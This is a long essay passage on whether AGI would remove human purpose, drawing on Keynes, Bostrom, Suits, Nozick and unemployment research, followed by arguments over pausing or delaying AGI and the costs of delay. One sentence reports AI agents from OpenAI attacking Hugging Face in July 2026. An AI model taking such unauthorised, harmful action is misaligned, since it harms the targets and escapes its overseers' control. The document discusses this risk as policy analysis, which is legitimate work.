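In the full best case, the accountant has a comfortable income and can help vote out a government she dislikes. But nobody needs her to do anything, and she still has to fill her days. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in the more advanced countries would be four to eight times as rich within a hundred years. They would then face the "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

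Keynes dreaded the change. He thought evolution had shaped people for the struggle to survive, and that many might have something like a nervous breakdown when that struggle ended. He pointed to people who already had no need to work. Many wives of well-off men no longer found cooking and cleaning satisfying, but could find nothing they enjoyed more. Most rich people without duties or ties had, in his view, "failed disastrously" to make good use of their freedom.

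This evidence is weak. Many employers at the time refused to hire married women, so the wives may have been unhappy because they could not have a career, not because they no longer had to clean. Keynes's verdict on the rich covered only those without ties, so it doesn't show that people with friends and family would fail too.

Incomes in rich countries have risen about as much as Keynes predicted, but people work far more than the fifteen hours a week he imagined. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom guesses that working time has fallen by perhaps a quarter. He thinks people took most of the gains as extra consumption, partly to outdo one another. If two billionaires each want the world's largest yacht, no amount of growth can satisfy both. But this rivalry would give people little reason to work after AGI, because once machines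 do everything more cheaply, working longer won't get anyone a bigger yacht.

Keynes also assumed that some useful work would be left. He wanted people to share it in three-hour shifts, and he thought it would still make sense to work for others after one's own needs were met. AGI could take away both outlets.

### Losing a job and losing the point of effort

If the accountant loses only her job, she can still keep the books for her daughter's football club, cook for her elderly father and learn Italian. If machines do all useful work, the club doesn't need her, and machines cook better meals for her father than she can. She would still have to learn Italian or get fit through her own effort, except in the most extreme case, where a machine could do even that for her. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, mentions two examples from the book: tiny robots that exercise the body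 during sleep, and brain editing that adds knowledge without study.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls a world where no practical purpose requires human effort "post-instrumental". He calls the end of paid work "shallow redundancy". Chace, a writer on AI, explains that people can then still be creative, have fun and do unpaid work they enjoy. In "deep redundancy", even pastimes such as gardening and exercise seem pointless, because there is an easier way to get whatever they produce.

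None of the survey definitions of AGI implies deep redundancy. HLMI would do the accountant's cooking, but a machine could qualify as HLMI without being able to edit her brain. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that downloading a skill would require a machine to read and rearrange perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells without changing the person too much. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, and that until then people will have to learn by reading, thinking and talking. The accountant could therefore spend decades in a world that doesn't need her bookkeeping but where she still has to practise to improve her Italian.

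### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem. His answer is a culture that teaches people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation, instead of preparing them mainly for jobs. Deep redundancy troubles him more. He compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. Without these demands, people might become what he calls "pleasure blobs".

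Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against this, according to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*. One is pleasure itself, which Bostrom thinks people dismiss too easily. Another is the content of experience, since a person can take pleasure in a beautiful landscape or in understanding a proof. People could also do things for their own sake, or adopt goals that require effort. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into 18 holes using only clubs, so a machine that dropped it in for her would not achieve that goal.

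The last defence is ties to other people. If a friend wants the accountant herself to give a speech at his wedding, no machine can do this for her, however good its speech. Traditions can work the same way, because a family that sends robots to perform its rituals hasn't really kept them up. Bostrom also expects people to notice subtler reasons for acting, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these reasons to stars, which the sun's brightness hides during the day.

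Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of this gimmicky. In its version of one proposal, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb will make a difference to someone. This does look like a trick, since the first person takes on the wish only to give the climber something to do. But the friend who wants a speech from the accountant would want it even if she had plenty of other things to do. Ties to other people therefore provide a purpose only as long as people keep wanting things from one another without being asked to.

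Another difficulty is that people might be able to edit their own minds. Chace mentions Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs and made hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, though his life looks boring from outside. He chose his contentment, whereas the World State in *Brave New World* forced it on its citizens, so it is harder to say that he has good reason to reject his life. If he is free to change his mind and knows what else he could do, the objection to his life seems to be mostly a matter of taste.

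### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits went further than Bostrom, arguing in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing games would be the main occupation of an ideal life. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner could reach the finishing line faster by cutting across the field, but she accepts a rule against it because she wants to run the race.

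Suits imagined a utopia in which everybody can instantly have any object or piece of knowledge. A man there who wants to build a house doesn't need one, and a scientist who wants to make a discovery could look up the answer. They carry on anyway, just as people solve crosswords without looking at the solution, so carpentry and science have become games.

Suits's book did the most to recommend a life of games, but he was unsure that people could live with one. At the end, the Grasshopper foresees that the builders and scientists will decide that lives spent on mere games are hardly worth living. They will then persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that old scientific problems need solving again.

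In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people should welcome the end of most paid work, because many jobs are insecure and put workers under their employers' control. But he worries that automation elsewhere in life will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. People could merge with machines to stay capable of important work, but Danaher prefers that they stop competing with machines and devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits with little practical importance. He calls this a virtual utopia, although it needn't involve computer simulations.

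Chess is the best test so far of whether people lose interest in an activity once machines are better at it. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. But chess is more popular than ever, and the website Chess.com had 100 million members by the end of 2022. Players train with computers but ban them from competition, so they only have to beat other people to win.

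Some players do mind that computers can beat them. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became the best player, there was an entity he could not defeat. Banning computers from competitions didn't give him back the chance to be the best at Go, which he had spent his life pursuing.

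Astral Codex Ten raises a different problem for sport. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift, and a contest would have little point. Chess isn't that predictable yet, since a program that can beat two grandmasters still can't predict which of them will win when they play each other. But in correspondence chess, where players may consult computers, most top-level games now end in draws. A game can survive machines that play it better if people can keep them out, which may become difficult once the machines are inside players' bodies.

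People still play chess even though machines play it better. But most players also have jobs, families and other reasons to get up in the morning, so the popularity of chess does not show that hobbies alone could give people enough purpose.

### The experience machine and the result machine

If the feeling of achievement were enough for people, they wouldn't even need games. The philosopher Robert Nozick tested this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

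People may refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate any life they wanted, partly because they dislike giving up the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half chose to stay. A preference that depends so much on where people start is weak evidence about what makes life good, though this doesn't prove Nozick wrong.

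Some philosophers reject Nozick's conclusion. Kraut (2024) argues in *Two Puzzles* that well-being consists only in what we feel and experience. He discusses Aristotle's remark that nobody would envy a virtuous person who slept through his whole life. Aristotle concluded that a good life requires virtuous activity, but a simpler explanation is that sleep involves little experience. According to the philosopher Nandi Theunissen, Kraut still thinks activity matters, but only for the experience it brings. If Kraut is right, the accountant's life could be excellent as long as it feels rich and absorbing to her.

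Games also pass Nozick's test, because someone who plays chess against a friend really is doing something, whether or not it is useful. Nozick's less famous "result machine", which would produce in the world any result its user would have produced, is closer to AGI. He found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them.

Whether AGI would take away a person's purpose depends on what that person wants. If a woman wants her father to eat well, a machine that cooks for him gives her what she wants, but not if she wants to look after him herself. A chess player wants to win by her own moves, so a machine can't win on her behalf. People who want to be useful to others have the most to lose, because they could no longer have both the best result and the satisfaction of having produced it.

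### A child who prefers the machine

Suppose a mother helps her ten-year-old son with fractions every evening until he decides he prefers an AI tutor, which explains them better and never gets tired or cross. She could forbid the tutor so that she can feel useful, but her son would then learn less. Chess tournaments also forbid computers, but when two players agree to do without them, neither is worse off.

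Bostrom accepts this conclusion for parenting in general. Cuthbertson quotes him suggesting that you might one day be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". But Bostrom told Bi that relationships are among the sources of purpose more likely to survive. He thinks continuing a relationship between two particular people is valuable, even if a robot could do everything the parent does better than the parent can.

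Most parents already send their children to teachers who know more mathematics than they do, and don't conclude that their children have no use for them. The mother could leave fractions to the tutor and spend the evening playing football with her son. She would lose one way of being useful to him but keep their relationship.

This works less well if the boy would also rather play with the machine, or tell it about his day. His mother could say that their relationship is valuable whether or not he wants to spend time on it, but that wouldn't give her anything to do in the evening. Bostrom wonders whether a dislike of AI companions is a prejudice of an older generation. Even if it is, his defence against a purposeless life relies on people wanting one another's company, and the LEAP panel expects relationships to suffer. Purpose may therefore depend more on whether people still prefer one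 another's company than on whether machines are better than they are.

### What unemployment does to people

Unemployment is the most common way for people to lose useful work, and it is bad for them. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. The average unemployed person was about half a standard deviation more distressed than the average employed person, which means more distressed than about 70% of people with jobs. Psychological problems affected 34% of the unemployed and 16% of the employed.

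Part of this difference arises because distressed people are more likely to lose jobs and less likely to find them. Paul and Moser judged this effect to be weak. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022) note in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* that distress rose by only about a fifth of a standard deviation in the studies that followed people as they became unemployed. They also analysed 46 samples from newer studies that followed people over time, and found preliminary evidence that unemployment and poor well-being each lead to the other.

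Loss of income can't be the whole explanation, because studies that take income into account still find harm. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist, argued that a job also gives people a structure for the day, contact with others outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status, and regular activity. She had seen people lose these things in Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only factory closed in 1929. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many books from the library, even after it stopped charging for loans. They were also very poor, so it is hard to know how much of their apathy came from idleness and how much from hunger and worry.

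### Why retirement helps

Retired people are out of work, as unemployed people are, but others don't expect them to have a job. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) used this difference to study why unemployment hurts, drawing on a German survey of the same people year after year. A 2011 version of the paper covers 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment and about 2,100 who retired from jobs.

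On a scale from 0 to 10, the average life satisfaction of unemployed people rose from 6.12 to 6.47 when they retired. For people who had been employed, it barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, so their days probably changed little. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that they became more satisfied because they no longer felt they were failing to do what society expected of them.

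Relief from looking for work also seems to matter. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, Hetschko and colleagues put the gain at about 0.3 points for a typical man with a partner, but at nearly 0.7 if he had been searching for a job before he retired. Women who had become unemployed for the first time shortly before retiring hardly gained at all. This fits the explanation based on social expectations if the expectation to have a job is stronger for men, but these women may also have been less unhappy to begin with.

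Other evidence suggests that expectations matter. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies in Britain and several other countries which found that the gap in well-being between unemployed and employed people is smaller where local unemployment is higher. They also cite their own earlier research, in which long-term unemployed people felt about as good during an ordinary day as employed people did, but were much less satisfied with their lives.

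### How much work, and how much money

For most people, a few hours of paid work a week seems to help mental health about as much as a full-time job, which suggests that being productive isn't the main thing they need. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues followed more than 70,000 people in Britain between 2009 and 2018. When people who were unemployed or at home looking after children took a job of eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average. For most groups, working more hours, up to 48 a week, made little further difference.

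Eight hours a week may be enough because even a small job provides colleagues, a routine and something to say when asked what one does for a living. Or people may need to be of some use, and one day a week satisfies that need. Kamerāde and colleagues' results don't show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be more than enough for mental health, if there were still work to share.

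Lottery winners receive money without stigma. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players five to 22 years after a draw. They reported in 2020 that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and that the difference did not fade with time. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Sudden wealth didn't generally ruin the winners' lives, contrary to popular stories.

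But most winners didn't give up work. An earlier study of Swedish winners, also by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini with Matthew Notowidigdo, found that people who won $100,000 earned only about $1,000 a year less afterwards. The lottery results are therefore much better evidence of the effect of money than of the effect of not working.

### A world with no useful work left

All of this evidence comes from societies where other people still had work to do. The German retirees had mostly spent decades in useful jobs, and many of them could still look after grandchildren or help a neighbour. The lottery winners could go to work whenever they liked. Nobody in these studies had grown up knowing there would never be anything useful for them to do.

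How we should extend the results to such a world depends on why unemployment hurts.

| Why unemployment might hurt | What would happen if nobody had useful work |
|---|---|
| People have too little money | A good allowance would solve the problem |
| They fail to meet an expectation that adults should work | The pain would fade as the expectation did, perhaps over a generation |
| They lose their routine and colleagues | Clubs, teams and courses could replace much of what they lost |
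| They are of no use to anyone | The problem would spread to everybody |

The retirement study suggests that stigma matters more than a lack of structure, since people became more satisfied without getting their routine or colleagues back. Structure seems to matter too, because the villagers of Marienthal suffered even though they had little reason to feel ashamed in front of neighbours who were also out of work. Stigma and a lack of structure may therefore explain much of the harm that people attribute to the loss of work itself. This is good news for the accountant, since a society without jobs could probably reduce both.

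The fourth row matters most here and is the hardest to test. A retired man who feels useful to his family looks the same in most surveys as one who doesn't need to feel useful. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find people who have enough money, company and respect but can't help anybody, and few such people exist.

### Does the worry survive the full best case?

In the full best case, voters could do a lot about the loss of purpose. They could share out the remaining work while it lasted, reserve certain jobs for people, and pay for clubs and sports grounds. They could also keep AI companions away from young children if most parents wanted that. But an accountant with a reserved job might not be proud of it if she knew a machine could do her work in a second.

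Even in the full best case, people would still have one necessary job, which is to hold those in power accountable. If AI systems voted on people's behalf and decided what they ought to want, leaders would no longer answer to the people. Astral Codex Ten complains that Bostrom barely discusses politics, even though a society without material problems would still have questions to settle. For example, if some people wanted to climb mountains where no machine would rescue them, others would have to decide whether a climber who had agreed to this could change her mind after falling into a crevasse.

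Voting gives a person little purpose, because a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Serving on a local council or citizens' jury would give people real responsibility. A country of ten million people could give each of them a year of this service every fifty years, with 200,000 people serving at any time. But for most people, it would take up only a small part of a long life.

The most common reply to this worry is that people don't need to be indispensable to live good lives. Astral Codex Ten points out that most people today aren't changing society or pursuing a great mission, and nobody thinks less of their lives for it. If the accountant had left her old job, the firm would have replaced her within a few weeks.

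A worker can be replaceable and still be useful. If a hospital needs 100 nurses and 150 people want the job, it can do without any one of them, but somebody still has to look after the patients, and each nurse can be proud of doing part of that work. With AGI, the patients would get the same or better care if all 150 stayed at home.

Retired people are therefore a better example than nurses. Many spend their time on friends, gardens and music, and may not mention being useful when they describe what makes their lives good. Children's lives can also go well although few people depend on them. If the accountant's retired aunt has a good life, it would be strange to say that the accountant couldn't have one by living the same way from the age of forty.

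Some theories of meaning imply that people whose effort was entirely redundant could not live meaningful lives. Hammerton cites the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life must be directed at what is good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate good things, which people in his utopia could do better than we can. Hammerton thinks this is a plausible view of meaning but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't work out how much pleasure and beauty it would take to make up for a lack of meaning.

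Even if Metz is right, a life can lack one kind of value and still be good overall. The accountant might have less meaning in her life than a nurse has today, but more health, friendship and time with her children. Most people would have no good reason to reject that life, so losing useful work doesn't by itself make the full best case a dystopia.

The end of necessary work would still be a real loss for people like Lee Sedol, and for anyone who cares more about helping others than about enjoying herself. They couldn't solve the problem by voting. Astral Codex Ten suggests that some might live like the Amish, in places without advanced machines, where they would go hungry if the corn didn't grow. Their work would be necessary again, but only because they had refused help. If a child there had an illness that a machine outside could cure, her parents would have to choose between her health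 and the way of life that gave them a purpose, and most would surely choose her health.

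## Reasons to hope AGI comes late, and what delay would cost

Parents who would let a machine cure their sick child have a good reason to want AGI soon, even if they dislike much of what comes with it. Many people still hope it is far off, for at least four reasons. Some want time to make AGI safe, and some want governments and other institutions to have time to adapt. Delay helps both groups only if people use the time well. Others would like to live out the kind of life they know, and delay helps them for as long as it lasts. A few don't want AGI at any date, and delay only postpones what they object to.

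### Time to make AGI safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a global ban on advanced AI, because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. But Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their colleague Rob Bensinger has said that the institute's leaders would regard never building AGI as the worst catastrophe in history.

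In October 2025 a group of scientists, religious leaders and celebrities called for a ban on superintelligence, which they defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks. They wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later counted over 50,000 signatories. Delay could give scientists time to reach a consensus, but the public might still object after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe.

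The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government only to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and pointed out that the request was to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Some signatories doubt that slowing down would work. Danny Sawyer of Google, mentioned in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thinks it could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

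By September, Dario Amodei wanted AI development to slow immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the July attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If so, a year of delay is more useful when AGI is close than when it is far off.

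But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". As its first speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls this wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Even if AI needed six more generations to become dangerous, as he supposes, the waiting periods would add up to only 12 weeks.

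Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thinks a year or two would not be enough either. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system, so neither he nor Amodei can point to a case that would settle how long the work takes.

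### Time for institutions to adapt

Sam Altman said in July that AI companies may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Amodei similarly wants more time for public deliberation.

Governments could do a lot with the extra time, from requiring audits of AI systems for secret loyalties to agreeing with other countries on how to tax capital. Ten years of delay would probably help more if it came while governments still depended on people's work.

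However, governments may waste the extra time. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Delaying AGI also wouldn't stop companies from replacing staff with the AI they already have. If they kept doing so for twenty years, people could lose much of their influence before AGI arrived.

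### Living out a familiar life

Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts survey, once put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. She wrote that she was more distressed than this figure alone would justify, because she found it hard to imagine life not going "off the rails" even if people survived. She expected superhuman AI to end or badly disrupt writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, and friendships in which people can be useful to each other, among other things. She didn't trust that the replacements would be good, or that anyone could reverse the change.

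Some readers replied that people had said the same about industrialisation, and that few would now go back to the Middle Ages. Grace thought they were calm only because the change felt distant. She suspected they would be less relaxed about a much smaller change, such as having to move to New York.

Delay would give Grace more years of the life she values, even if nobody did anything useful with the time. But it would have to be long to cover most of a young child's life. LEAP's experts in effect give a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057. Someone who is 50 now would then be 81, while a child born this year would be 31, with most of her life still to come.

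The child might mind less, though. Grace learned to take pride in skills before machines had them, whereas someone who grew up with capable AI might build her life around other things. A slow transition could therefore spare many people the loss, because those who would have felt it most would have died of old age before the transition was complete. That would be a benefit of delay, but those same people would also miss any cure for ageing.

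### No AGI at any date

Supporters of the October 2025 statement don't all want the same thing. Some reject superintelligence itself. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls it "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who also calls it immoral. They would prefer controllable tools for specific problems, such as curing diseases. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says the statement only proposes requiring adequate safety measures.

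Someone who thinks AGI is wrong in itself would be satisfied only by a ban that lasts as long as anyone is able to build it. That is much harder to achieve than a pause of a few years, and people would have to face other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, without AGI's help. Specialised tools might still provide many of the medical benefits, and people would lose less from a ban as those tools improved.

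### What experts and the public want

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AI's effects over the next twenty years. The figures below are the shares of each group who expected the overall effect on the United States to be positive, and who expected people to get better or worse at particular things.

| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
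| Positive effect on the United States | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

If the same experts answered the first and third questions, at least 26% of them expect AI to be good for the country and bad for relationships. So even people who are optimistic overall may expect to lose something important. But the questions were about AI in general, and the panel forecast a less than 50% chance that AGI will exist within twenty years, so many panellists were presumably describing a world without it.

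Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about superhuman AI more directly in 2023. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The survey also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. 35% chose slower than the pace at the time, 27% the same and 38% faster. Only about 5% chose "much slower". The survey predates the security incidents and safety pauses of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

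Americans seem more cautious. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports, by Hardin's account, that 64% of 2,000 adults surveyed thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The other 95% includes anyone who was unsure, so the institute's president, Max Tegmark, was wrong to conclude that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence.

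The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute campaigns for regulation, and an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks. People who want superintelligence delayed until it is safe haven't said whether they would accept ten more years of cancer deaths in exchange for that delay.

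### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 62 million people die each year, most of them from illness and old age. If superintelligence cured both, a great many people would die during a delay who could otherwise have been saved.

Suppose that AGI, if it goes well, ends nearly all deaths at once, and count only the 8.2 billion or so people alive now. A year's delay then means 62 million more deaths. Cutting the chance that AGI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts that chance by more than 62/82 of a point, or about 0.76 points.

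That is easy if the risk is large and the time is useful. If the risk is 10%, a year of safety work only has to bring it down to about 9.2%. But if the risk is 1%, a year of work has to remove three-quarters of it. So people who agree on the value of a life can still disagree about delay because they estimate the risk differently.

The threshold also falls somewhat as the risk rises, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, delay causes half as many extra deaths on average, and a reduction of about 0.38 points is enough.

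Longer delays work the same way. Suppose the risk today is 20%, so a person has an 80% chance of surviving if AGI arrives now. After ten years at the present death rate, about 93% of people alive today would still be alive. If the delay cut the risk to 2%, a person's chance of surviving both the wait and AGI's arrival would rise to 91%, but if it cut the risk only to 15%, that chance would fall slightly, to 79%. So a long pause could save many lives or lead to some additional deaths, depending on how quickly safety research progresses.

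For a pause of a year or two, Bostrom's models of timing overstate the number of deaths by a factor of about three. They assume a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, whereas only about one person in 130 dies each year at present. The true rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the overstatement would be smaller for a longer pause.

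### If success is less good than hoped

In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes people would live another 40 years on average without it, and 1,400 with it if it didn't kill them. People would live 1,400 years on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it immediately kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

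The result depends on how long and how good life would be after a successful launch. Launching is worthwhile on this measure when the risk is below 1 − 40/(L × q), where L is the number of years people could then expect to live and q is how good each of those years would be compared with a year today.

| Life after AGI | Highest acceptable risk if people live 1,400 more years | If they live 60 more years |
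|---|---|---|
| Twice as good as now | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| As good as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Half as good as now | 94.3% | None, even if launching is perfectly safe |

Halving the quality of life hardly matters on this measure when there are 1,400 years to gain, but it determines whether hurrying is worthwhile when there are only 60. The minimal best case could include long-lasting tyranny or unemployment without income, so someone who expects that kind of success and only modest advances in medicine has no reason to hurry.

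A year's delay is also easier to justify if AGI would bring only modest medical advances. Suppose AGI prevented a quarter of deaths and gave each person it saved another ten years. Waiting a year would then mean losing 155 million years of life. In a catastrophe, 8.2 billion people would lose about 40 years each, or 328 billion in total. The reduction in catastrophe risk needed to justify the delay therefore falls from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.05.

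Delay could also make a good outcome more likely if people survive. If a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as everyone dying, cutting its probability by 1.5 percentage points would justify a year's delay under the original assumptions, even if the risk of extinction stayed the same. Safety work alone might not reduce that probability, but the legal and political preparations described above could.

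### Whose lives count

Old and young people have conflicting interests in when AGI arrives, which averages hide. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying in the next year, while a healthy person in her early twenties has less than a 0.1% chance. If both care only about their own survival, the older person should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk from AGI by at least about five percentage points, while a cut of a tenth of a point would be more than enough for the younger person.

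Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch of AGI, so giving priority to the worst off is a reason to hurry. But many old people would rather protect their grandchildren than gain a few more years themselves. He replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, and that the two effects might roughly cancel out. He seems to dismiss the objection too easily, since parents often accept risks to themselves that they would not accept for their children.

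The calculation also leaves out future generations. If extinction would prevent ten times as many future lives as there are people alive today, and those lives count equally, the threshold falls from 0.76 points to about 0.07. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

Bostrom left future generations out of the 2026 paper to see what follows if only existing people matter. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In reply to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said he wasn't claiming this moral view was correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible one. The distinction is important because most people care about more than how many years they can expect to live. Bostrom points out that few would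 accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and some of his later models allow for this.

### People who want AGI sooner

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, in 2025. Barnett thinks policy should usually favour the billions of people alive today over speculative effects millions of years from now. He has said he would often accept a noticeable increase in AI risk in return for faster progress.

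Under the assumptions of the simple calculation, accepting some added risk to get AGI sooner can be reasonable. If bringing AGI forward by a year raised the risk of everyone dying by half a percentage point, it would cause 41 million deaths on average and save 62 million lives. A two-point increase would cause 164 million deaths on average. So speeding up is justified only if the added risk is small or the medical benefit is large and fairly certain. The full automation Barnett welcomes must also not leave people so poor or powerless that their longer lives are much worse.

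Amodei values the same medical benefits. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants to slow down, because he thinks a short delay would reduce the danger a lot. He and Barnett seem to disagree more about how much risk an extra year of work would remove than about how good AGI could be.

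### When and how to pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system capable of AGI. In his more detailed models, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then slower progress as the easier problems run out. For many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it widely.

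Pausing once AGI is built would give researchers time when they could learn the most. But during the pause, a few people would have sole use of the most capable system in the world, which would make a coup more likely. Thieves could also steal the system, and rivals would have time to catch up. Outside evaluators and strong security would therefore need to be in place before AGI exists, and preparing them takes time too.

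Pausing earlier has different problems. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly once it ended, leaving people less time to adapt than if there had been no pause. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a lot of surveillance, which could help a dictator.

Most of these problems arise from forcing people to stop. If AGI came late because it was hard to build, nobody would have to police a ban or worry about cheating. People can therefore hope that AGI is far off and oppose a pause without contradicting themselves. But if AGI turns out to be easy to build, a deliberate slowdown may be the only way to get more time.
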